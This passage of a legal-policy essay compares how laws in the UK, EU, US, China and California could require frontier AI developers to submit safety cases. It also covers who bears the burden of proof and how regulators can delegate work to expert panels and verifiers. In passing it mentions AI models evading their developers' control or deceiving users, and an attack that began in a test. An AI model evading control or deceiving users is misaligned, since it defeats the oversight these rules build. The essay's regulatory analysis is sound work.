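British nuclear law requires safety cases through site licences. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to operate a reactor without a site licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence. Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Breaching a condition is an offence.

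The regulator formally accepts only some safety cases. Under condition 22, the licensee must classify changes to existing plant by their importance to safety, and the regulator can require its consent before a given change begins or moves to the next stage. The licensee reviews minor changes itself.

This model would suit frontier AI better in one respect, because developers constantly adjust their models, tools and safeguards, and a regulator could not accept a new case for each adjustment. A licence could let the company approve small changes itself and require the regulator's consent for large ones, such as giving a model control over the company's own security systems. However, the company would decide which changes count as large, so it could class a major change as minor and avoid review until an inspector noticed.

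### China's assessment before public launch

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service is open to the public and could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials have interpreted this condition broadly, so it covers most public chatbots.

The article requires an assessment and a filing but does not mention acceptance. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices examine the assessment, often test the model themselves, and publish lists of services that have completed the filing. Companies wait until the filing is complete before launching, so a provider has to satisfy the regulator first, as an offshore operator does.

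Technical guidance from 2024 gave the assessors numerical pass marks. For example, they had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. Such a rule is easy to apply, but much of the testing concerned political content and other prohibited material. A pass would therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. The rules also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering a service to the public in China, so the model in the example demand would need no assessment.

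### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025 US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over any material the programme needed, which could include code, training data and model weights, and could not release their systems if they did not comply.

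The bill makes release depend on the developer's cooperation but sets no safety standard that the model must meet. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but could not refuse permission because of them. A developer that handed over everything could therefore release the model even after an alarming report. The developer would have to provide materials and "detailed information" about the system, but not a safety case arguing that it is safe.

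Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill gives the department no formal power to oversee developers, but calls it a de facto regulatory scheme because companies would face penalties for withholding information. That seems a fair description of the incentives. The bill would also require the department to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days, so its sponsors evidently saw the programme as a first step. The bill provides no new funding and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January.

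The ban on release would not affect a model that only employees use, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. The duties to take part and supply materials are wider, applying to anyone who designs or produces a covered system for use in commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. The Energy Department could therefore demand the weights of a model still in training, and refusing would cost at least $1 million a day, more than a thousand times the FTC's daily penalty.

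### Licences for training and release

Some campaigners want developers to need permission before training a model, not just before releasing it. ControlAI, a group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* that UK AISI become a licensing regulator. A developer would need a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Operators of large data centres and companies building applications on a licensed model would also need licences, though applications that added no significant capability would be approved automatically. No one could develop or deploy a system for which a robust safety case "cannot be made".

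A developer applying to train a model cannot yet show how it will behave. ControlAI would therefore ask applicants for detailed plans to reduce risks, including procedures for shutting the system down. A regulator could add stages, as the nuclear regulator does, and require consent again when training passes a set point or tests reveal a new ability. Without stages, the regulator would have to either grant licences based on predictions or refuse nearly everyone.

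In the United States, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator's newsletter amuse on X. By contrast, the president's framework for contact between developers and the government before release is expressly voluntary and creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

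### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026, after the company circulated it in Congress. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Anthropic based the draft on its June policy framework, whose rules covered developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

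The draft would let developers release models without first getting the government's permission. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic (over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Even after finding such a risk, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other agency or official could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, CNA reported.

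The FRONTIER Act sets a similar threshold of harm and also puts the burden of proof on the government, but it would let the government stop a model before meeting that burden. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Commerce could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days based on a preliminary determination, and then a final order of up to 90 days. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order.

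| Regime or proposal | Who has to show what | Position until someone decides |
|---|---|---|
| UK offshore rules | The operator, that it has identified and controlled major hazards | The platform may not operate |
| UK nuclear licence | The licensee, that the operation is safe | Work that needs consent may not begin |
| China's pre-launch assessment | The provider, that its service meets the security requirements | In practice, the provider may not launch |
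| ControlAI's training licence | The developer, that it has adequate plans to reduce risk | The developer may not train the model |
| S. 2938 | The developer, only that it has taken part and supplied the materials | Release is lawful once it has complied |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Use continues until Commerce issues an order |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce, that the model poses an imminent risk of a listed kind | Use continues until a judge orders a halt |

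The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose tests suggest that a model might help someone make a pathogen, but experts disagree about how to interpret them. Under rules like the offshore ones, the developer would have to wait because it hadn't demonstrated safety. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would probably stay in use because Commerce hadn't proved an imminent risk. The developer also has most of the evidence, so requiring the government to prove its case gives the harder task to the party with less information.

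The draft would reduce that disadvantage by requiring evaluators to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports journalist Shakeel Hashim's objection that evaluators could certify themselves and would need no licence. Bullock, who thought the 2024 reporting proposal was probably lawful, expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The laboratory could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but the evaluator might still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

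A serious argument for involving a judge is that an official with the power to stop a model could use it against a company the administration disliked, or could overreact to a frightening headline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut both off for every customer to ensure compliance. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. The order resembles an export control, so the draft might not prevent another one unless its wording covered export rules.

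Federal courts can also move quickly, and in ordinary cases a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or even hours. How much protection the public would lose under Anthropic's draft therefore depends on whether a judge could order a short halt on preliminary evidence, and on how much proof a longer halt would require. If Commerce first had to fully prove that a catastrophe was imminent, the model could cause the harm before the court ruled.

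Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has said that the clause overriding state laws is not precise enough and has promised to rewrite it, though that revision would not in itself change who has to prove what.

### Can a regulator judge the cases?

HSE can compare a new platform with the many it already knows, but no AI regulator has that experience. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the work the Act would give one new office in the Commerce Department, including licensing verifiers, defining when a model has changed substantially, processing incident reports and advising on emergency orders.

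The main difficulty would be hiring enough people to check the evidence in each case, rather than the number of cases. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. If five companies each submitted six models or major changes a year, reviews of that length would occupy ten full-time staff. But the outside reviewers could not check much of the evidence, and a regulator that accepted cases would have to. It would need several times as many people, and would have to hire them from the companies it regulated or compete with those companies for them.

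One answer is to pay outsiders to do the technical work. The offshore rules rely on independent verifiers, and US nuclear regulators consult a standing committee of experts on reactor safety. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce license verification organisations. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, defends it on the grounds that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable, though this helps only if Commerce can tell when that has happened.

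Officials who lack the expertise to assess a safety case would find it even harder to prove in court that a model was dangerous, so this is not a reason to prefer Anthropic's draft. Under a permission regime, they can at least tell the developer that they do not understand its argument and ask for a better one.

Delay is a stronger objection. Six months is a small part of an oil platform's life, but a frontier model may be out of date in that time. Waiting also hurts new companies more than established ones, because new companies have fewer products to bring in revenue. The newsletter amuse on X compares the risk to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban. The writer accepts that the FRONTIER Act spares small developers its heaviest duties, but worries that too few verifiers will qualify.

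A legislator could shorten the wait by requiring acceptance only for the most capable models, letting regulators comment during training, and exempting minor changes. The law could also treat a case as accepted if the regulator has not replied by a deadline. This would protect developers from regulatory delays, but an understaffed regulator would approve models by default. Letting the regulator extend the deadline once, with written reasons, would be safer.

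### Can an accepted case still be wrong?

A company can write a safety case to satisfy a reader and learn nothing from it. A well-known British example is the safety case that contractors prepared for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. Soon afterwards, in 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, had treated the safety case as a formality, and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft.

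An AI developer could make the same mistake by starting from a planned release date and collecting evidence that supports it. The offshore rules partly guard against this by requiring the company to follow its own safety case and an independent person to examine the equipment. An AI law could similarly let testers check the main claims on the model itself. Developers could comply only on paper under every alternative too, but a safety case at least requires them to state a claim that others can prove false.

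The hardest problem is deciding what a good enough case looks like. An offshore operator must show that it complies with safety law, including a duty to reduce certain risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and engineers have decades of data on fires, valves and structural failures. Nobody has comparable data on how often a frontier model deceives its users or how much it helps an amateur attacker. Under the FRONTIER Act, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Fathom praises this as a single public standard that leaves test methods free to improve. Two honest experts could still apply this standard to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, because it includes no method for weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death.

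A regulator that has to accept or refuse safety cases without settled criteria will have wide discretion, and developers will find its decisions hard to predict. The regulator could publish its decisions and reasons so that a standard develops case by case, but the first applicants would still bear most of the uncertainty. A government might reasonably begin by requiring approval only for the few abilities with the most advanced tests, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. On harder questions, developers would only have to file their cases until the evidence improves.

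Waiting for perfect criteria also has drawbacks. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act because it would let the government see a great deal but act only on large events. Fathom, which supports the bill, also wants officials to be able to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A permission regime lets officials act early because they can refuse a release over a gap in the safety case alone.

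### The example demand when internal use needs acceptance

If Parliament modelled rules for frontier models on the offshore regulations and counted use by employees as operation, the developer in the example would already be operating its model, because it uses the model internally. Unless Parliament included a transitional period, every further day of use would be an offence, whether or not an official had sent a letter.

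The official would no longer need to demand a new safety case, because the developer could not lawfully use the model without one. The 30-day deadline would also be unnecessary, because the developer would have to submit the case months before it wanted to start using the model and would press for a quick decision. The official could request the existing test results as further information needed to decide whether to accept the case.

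Access for outside testers would still be less certain. Under the offshore regulations, the operator, not the authorities, appoints the verifier. An official could put strong pressure on a developer by refusing to accept the safety case until someone had tested the model independently. But the developer might argue that a duty to provide information did not require it to open its systems to a particular laboratory. An AI statute should expressly allow the regulator to appoint testers, and should specify what access they get.

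The American bills would affect the same developer differently. Under S. 2938, it could keep using the model internally but would have to hand over materials for testing. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, it could also keep using the model unless the government acted. However, the FRONTIER Act includes a narrow power to obtain documents from very large developers, which would include this company if it had spent enough on AI development. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text on the website of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would let Commerce order an extra assessment of such a company after a serious incident or a substantial change to its model. Officials could then request the unredacted report and its supporting materials, which might well include test logs.

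A rule on internal use also has to define when use begins. A developer must run a model to gather the test evidence for a convincing safety case, so it could never get a case accepted if the law banned all use before acceptance. The offshore regulations avoid this problem by tying the start of production to a physical event, either when the operator starts drilling a well that may release petroleum or when it first brings petroleum onto the platform through a pipeline or well. An AI law could say that use begins when a model first does ordinary work for the company, or when it first runs outside an isolated test environment. The July attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so an exemption for testing would need its own rules on containment.

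Enforcement would be harder than it is for offshore oil platforms. Inspectors can see whether a platform is producing oil, but a model used only by a few hundred employees leaves no sign outside the company. The regulator would not have to chase a missing safety case, but it would still have to find out that the model existed, and for that it would need notices of large training runs, reports from data centres or employees willing to come forward.

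## Giving an advisory body a role in the demand

Officials who cannot judge a safety case themselves can consult an advisory body, a panel or institute that gives expert advice but cannot bind companies. The body may do most of the technical work behind a demand, but it normally cannot issue the demand because the law gives that power to someone else. Its involvement can strengthen the demand or expose it to challenge, depending on which part of the work the regulator hands over.

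### Dividing the work

Requiring a safety case involves four steps: deciding to demand it, setting its content, reviewing it, and acting on the review. The first step creates a duty for the company, and the last may lead to a fine or a restriction on the model. Both require weighing the public risk against the burden on the company, and the body that holds the power has to do that weighing itself. Advisers can recommend either step and supply the evidence for it.

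Advisers have more freedom over the content of the demand. A panel can draft the questions and suggest tests, as long as the regulator adopts the draft as its own. Much of this work is technical, such as choosing the hacking tasks that best represent a real attack. But a regulator that also lets its advisers settle how much risk is acceptable has delegated part of the decision.

Review is the easiest task to give an advisory body, because experts can read a safety case, run tests and report flaws without making any decisions. The regulator still needs permission to show them the safety case, since a power to obtain trade secrets does not automatically include a power to share them. For example, section 705 of the Defense Production Act forbids the government from disclosing information that a company has asked it to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it is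 contrary to the interest of national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to deal with that restriction before giving a developer's safety case to a panel of academics.

### How far EU institutions can delegate

The EU's basic rule on delegation comes from Meroni v High Authority (1958). The High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission, charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. It delegated the running of the scheme to two bodies set up under Belgian private law, which worked out how much companies owed. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment, and the Court of Justice annulled it.

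The Court held that an institution can delegate only powers it holds itself, that it must do so expressly, and that the recipient must observe the same duties, such as giving reasons. The institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, which a court can check against objective criteria, but not a discretion so wide that the recipient makes policy. The High Authority had said that it adopted the two bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them, and the Court took this as a sign that the High Authority had handed over the decision itself.

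The Court was more permissive in 2014. After the financial crisis, EU legislators had let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, ban short selling in emergencies. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The United Kingdom, then a member state, argued that ESMA had too much discretion. The Court disagreed, noting that ESMA could act only if a threat to markets or financial stability had cross-border implications and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA also had to consult other bodies and review any ban at least every three months. The Court added that legislators had created ESMA and that the EU courts could review its decisions.

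EU legislators could let a panel demand documents from AI developers if they narrowly defined when it could do so and what it could request, but they have not done this. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose models, and under the Meroni doctrine the Commission cannot pass its discretion to outside experts by an internal decision. This limit does not affect the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

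### What the EU's scientific panel can set in motion

The AI Act lets a panel of independent experts ask the Commission to act. The Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise on subjects including systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

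Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. At least 31 of the panel's 60 members, a simple majority, must support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or seek changes to it, and must close the alert if it decides to do none of these. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so the office can gain time by asking the panel for more detail.

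The panel can also ask for information from a provider under Article 91(3). The member leading a task, known as the rapporteur, needs authorisation from at least a third of the panel (20 members). The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office weighs the request against the provider's interest in protecting its trade secrets, again within two weeks. If it agrees, it may prepare a request for the Commission to issue. If it refuses, it must give the panel reasons.

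A request initiated by the panel may cover more than an ordinary one. The Commission's own requests for additional information must help it assess compliance with the Act, whereas under Article 91(3) the information only has to be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. A panel working on better tests for dangerous capabilities might want to know how several companies run their tests, even if nobody suspected a breach.

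Article 91(3) appears to contain a cross-reference mistake. The European Commission's text refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that paragraph describes who can be a member and refers to the next paragraph for the tasks. A provider could raise the point, though a court would probably disregard the mistake.

If the Commission obtains the information, only the rapporteur and the panel members assigned to help with the task get access, for a limited time and through a secure system. The rapporteur must first describe how the group will protect the information and promise to use it only for the stated purpose. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

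Panel members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. The panel can also hold hearings with companies and others. Developers do not have to attend, and the panel's secretariat must publish the conclusions, so hearings are better suited to general questions of method than to the details of an unreleased model.

During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They sign confidentiality declarations and publish declarations of interest, which also cover relevant circumstances of close relatives. They may not delegate their responsibilities, so a professor could not have a doctoral student review a provider's documents. The Commission can dismiss members who break these rules.

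### Outside experts who test models for the Commission

Article 92(2) lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission still decides whether to evaluate the model, what access to request and what to do about the results. To stay within Meroni, the Commission should clearly limit the experts' job to measuring and reporting, and leave the judgement about acceptable risk to its officials.

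Under Article 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission can find these experts in three ways. It can publish an open call, which may produce a standing list for later use, buy the service through a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Direct appointment is probably the fastest route, but someone who helped write an alert about a model could then be appointed to test it. The Commission must check whether the testing would compromise the member's current work for the panel, but the rules do not clearly address whether work on the alert might make the member a biased tester. A developer could rely on the general duty of EU institutions to act impartially, so the Commission would be safer choosing someone who had not worked on the alert.

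When the European Commission assesses whether an expert is independent, it must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has tested models for the Commission before. None of these facts automatically rules an expert out. Experts must declare their interests and keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

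*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compares the draft rules for AI with the stricter conflict-of-interest rules at the European medicines and food safety agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five. Uuk did not want the AI rules to be that strict immediately, because so few people are qualified to test frontier models. Uuk proposed letting people move straight from a developer to testing until August 2028, but barring testers from taking a job with a provider for 12 months after their appointment.

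The final regulation includes the declaration of interest that Uuk found missing from the draft, but not the 12-month restriction, so a tester could assess a provider's model and join the company soon afterwards.

A provider can submit written objections to a particular expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not qualify. It may also do so if the expert stops protecting confidential information adequately, or if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence. Nothing in the regulation suspends the test while the Commission considers an objection, so the provider would have to give access in the meantime or ask the EU courts for an interim order.

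### Advisory committees under US law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups of outsiders that federal agencies set up or use for collective advice. Unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, these groups may only advise, and the President or a federal officer must decide what to do with the advice.

If BIS wanted a panel of professors to help draft its section 705 questions, it would have to give the panel a charter, balance its membership, send a federal official to every meeting and normally let the public attend. BIS could close the parts of a meeting that dealt with trade secrets or classified information, so the panel could still review a safety case in private.

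Breaking these rules can leave the demand open to challenge. In 1994 a federal appeals court barred the Fish and Wildlife Service from using a scientific report on a rare sturgeon because the panel that produced it had not followed the Act. Other courts have been more reluctant to impose such a bar, but a developer could ask a judge to stop BIS from relying on questions that a panel drafted at unlawfully closed meetings. BIS could avoid the Act by consulting experts individually or by using a team made up entirely of federal employees, such as CAISI staff.

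The Act does not settle how much of a decision an agency can leave to others. The leading case is US Telecom Association v. FCC (2004), which concerned a law that required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide when established telephone companies had to share parts of their networks with competitors. The FCC passed much of this decision to state utility commissions, which knew local markets better, and the federal appeals court in Washington held that it had acted unlawfully. The court explained that an agency is presumed to be able to delegate to its own subordinates, but can delegate to outsiders, even public bodies, only if Congress has authorised it.

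The Commerce Department could therefore pass its section 705 power to CAISI, one of its own units, but not to a state agency or to METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models.

The court accepted that outsiders may gather facts and give advice. It also allowed an agency to make its approval depend on an outsider's decision if the condition is reasonable. Under a permission regime, a federal agency might therefore require a report from an accredited laboratory before considering a safety case. But the court warned that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions under the label of advice.

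### Private bodies and the US Constitution

Congress itself faces limits when it gives power to private parties. In Carter v. Carter Coal Company (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with representatives of most miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected in particular to giving companies power over their competitors. Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal Company v. Adkins, it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

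The Court returned to the subject in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). The FCC charges telecoms companies a levy to subsidise phone and internet services. Each quarter a private non-profit company estimates how much money the programmes will need, and that estimate largely determines the levy. The estimate takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The challengers argued that the FCC had been approving the figures without real scrutiny, but the Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. It treated the company as an adviser because the FCC appoints the company's directors, approves its budget, makes the rules it must follow and can revise its estimates.

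An AI agency could use the Consumers' Research ruling to defend relying on private reviewers, but the comparison is imperfect. The non-profit in that case follows detailed rules for estimating costs, while no comparable rules exist for deciding whether a safety case is convincing. A court might also be less tolerant of a private body that could compel answers itself. A 2020 federal law lets a private authority that polices horse racing issue subpoenas, and appeals courts disagreed about whether such enforcement powers are constitutional. In 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider in light of Consumers' Research.

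### The reactor safety committee

Congress can also require an agency to obtain advice without making the advice binding. One example is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews the safety of American nuclear reactors. In 1956 the committee doubted there was enough evidence to show that Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned near Detroit, could run safely. The Atomic Energy Commission allowed construction anyway and at first withheld the committee's report. Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee permanent and requiring its reports on reactor applications to be made public, except for classified material. Fermi 1 was built, and part of its fuel melted in 1966.

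The committee has up to 15 members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses reactors, appoints them and may reject their advice. But the regulator cannot skip a review that the statute requires, and a court considering a licence could compare the regulator's reasons with the committee's.

Unlike CAISI's testing, the committee also has some protection from the White House under the statute. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the committee's staff and functions cut to the minimum needed to meet its statutory obligations, but he could not abolish its reviews by order.

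A law that gave a committee the same role for frontier AI would need to specify which safety cases the committee must review and set a deadline for each review, so that a slow committee could not hold up releases. It would also need to require the regulator to publish the committee's report, with trade secrets removed, alongside the final decision.

### Delegating to officials and outsiders in Britain

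In Barnard v National Dock Labour Board (1953), a port manager suspended London dockers without pay. The power to discipline them belonged to the local dock labour board, which had let the manager use it. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect, because the board had no authority to delegate the power and could not validate the suspensions by approving them afterwards. Lord Justice Denning accepted that public bodies can often delegate administrative tasks. Collecting test results from AI developers looks administrative, but penalising a developer for breaking the rules would be much closer to the disciplinary power in Barnard.

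Ministers have more freedom to act through their own officials. During the Second World War, an official requisitioned Carltona's food factory, and the company argued that the minister should have considered the matter personally. The Court of Appeal disagreed in Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943). A minister has too many functions to perform alone, so officials act in the minister's name, and the minister answers to Parliament for what they do.

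UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. If Parliament gave the Secretary of State a power to demand safety cases, the Carltona principle would normally allow a suitably senior official at UK AISI to sign the demand without a formal delegation. An outside panel could not sign it, because its members are not the minister's officials. If Parliament instead made UK AISI a separate regulator, the principle would no longer apply, and the statute would need to give the new body its own powers.

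### Private verifiers in California

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", a status for those that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end that status, for instance after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as the first framework of its kind in the United States.

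Under SB 813, hiring a verifier is voluntary, and a verifier cannot demand anything from a developer that refuses to cooperate. An earlier version would have given developers a strong reason to take part, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it. Legislators also dropped a proposed state commission that, according to the California State Assembly, would have published minimum and advanced safety standards for auditors to apply.

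The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), deals with registration and independence. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register with the same agency. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work. The individuals doing the audit may not seek a job with the company during the audit, or have held a responsible position there in the area under audit during the previous 12 months. The report must describe any material gaps in the access the auditor received. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can meet several of these requirements by following their own professional standards.

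California will therefore regulate AI auditors even though SB 53, unlike the Illinois law, requires no audits.

SB 813 lets verifiers charge market rates if the payment does not depend on the result, but it does not expressly cover free computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. The California agency could treat credits on that scale as a form of dependence, but a small verifier might be unable to do the work without them. The agency could ask verifiers to disclose such help and to refuse credits that come with conditions on what they test or publish.

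### Ball's opt-in certification

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed giving private certifiers more influence. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one, submit to yearly audits and receive immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. The immunity would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

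To discourage developers from picking the least demanding certifier, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the immunity of every company it had certified. However, this could make the commission reluctant to punish a certifier that many leading companies used.

A certifier in this system could make a safety case a condition of certification. The developer would have no legal duty to supply one, but would risk its immunity if it refused. The immunity would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models, so it would offer little direct benefit for the internal model in the example demand. But Ball wants certifiers to oversee whole companies, including their internal models, so a developer might have to answer questions about its internal model to keep the immunity for its public products.

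A developer that opted in would find it hard to argue that Congress had unlawfully placed it under private control. Victims of misuse would have a stronger argument, because a certificate they had no say in would take away their right to sue. The commission would also have less control over certifiers than the FCC has over its non-profit, because Ball would deny the commission broad rulemaking powers and let certifiers write their own standards. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by requiring the commission to approve each set of standards.

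### The example demand from the panel and from the regulator

If the EU's scientific panel sent the example demand in its own name, the developer could refuse all three items, even if all 60 members had signed, because Article 91 lets only the Commission request information. A developer could also refuse a demand from an American advisory committee or a British expert panel without statutory powers. The EU panel could respond by sending the AI Office an alert, but a refusal alone would hardly justify one.

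The regulator should issue a new demand with a new deadline rather than endorse this letter after the original deadline has passed. In Barnard, later approval could not validate an act by someone without authority. American courts sometimes accept later approval from the official who held the power, but a new demand avoids a dispute over whether that approval is valid.

Now suppose the panel's rapporteur collects 20 authorisations and takes the same questions to the AI Office. Officials check which questions are necessary, drop any that are excessive, and prepare a request for the Commission to send under Article 91. The questions may have changed very little, but the developer now risks a fine of up to 300 million euros if it refuses. The 30 days run from the Commission's request.

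| Legal basis | Panel issues the demand | Regulator issues it after considering the panel's advice |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not binding | Binding for test results and the reasoning about risk; access needs a separate decision |
| Section 705 in the US | Not binding | Binding for test results if BIS ties them to the Act; a new safety case is arguable and access doubtful |
| A future UK power for the Secretary of State | Not binding | Binding as far as the statute allows |

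Expert advice can help a regulator show that its demand is necessary, but it cannot extend the regulator's powers. If the AI Act does not cover a model that only employees use, the Commission cannot demand documents about it, even if the panel thinks the model is dangerous. Similarly, BIS cannot use a committee's recommendation to turn a power to inspect property into a power to send in outside testers.

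### When following advice becomes unlawful

A regulator may agree with its advisers, but it acts unlawfully if it lets them make the decision. In the British planning case H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse such applications while the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that belonged to the housing minister. A regulator with a fixed policy of demanding a safety case whenever an outside panel recommended one could be challenged on the same ground.

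EU courts also expect institutions to judge for themselves. In Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002), the court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's scientific committee had not supported the ban. The judges said experts have scientific authority but lack democratic legitimacy and political responsibility. The institutions must therefore decide how much risk is acceptable, and if they depart from the advice, their reasons must be of comparable scientific quality to it.

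A regulator's frequent agreement with its advisory panel is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since a good panel will often be right. A court would want to know whether officials could have decided differently and whether they considered doing so. Officials can show this with a short record of who read the advice, which questions they changed or dropped, and how they answered the developer's objections. They can adopt the panel's text word for word if the record explains why. If an official signs an hour after receiving a 90-page recommendation, or tells the developer that only the panel can change the questions, a judge will have reason to doubt that the regulator made the decision itself.

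The regulator needs at least one official who understands the panel's analysis well enough to disagree with it. Officials do not have to repeat the analysis themselves.

Legislators might want to require the regulator to issue a demand whenever a majority of the panel votes for one. The British Parliament could do this with clear words, because it can give legal powers to any body it chooses. EU legislators would have to define the panel's power about as narrowly as they defined ESMA's. In the United States, members whose votes triggered binding demands would probably be exercising significant federal authority, and the Constitution limits who may appoint them. If Congress left the votes with private experts who held no federal office, a developer could also cite Carter Coal to challenge a demand.

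## Relying on voluntary testing agreements

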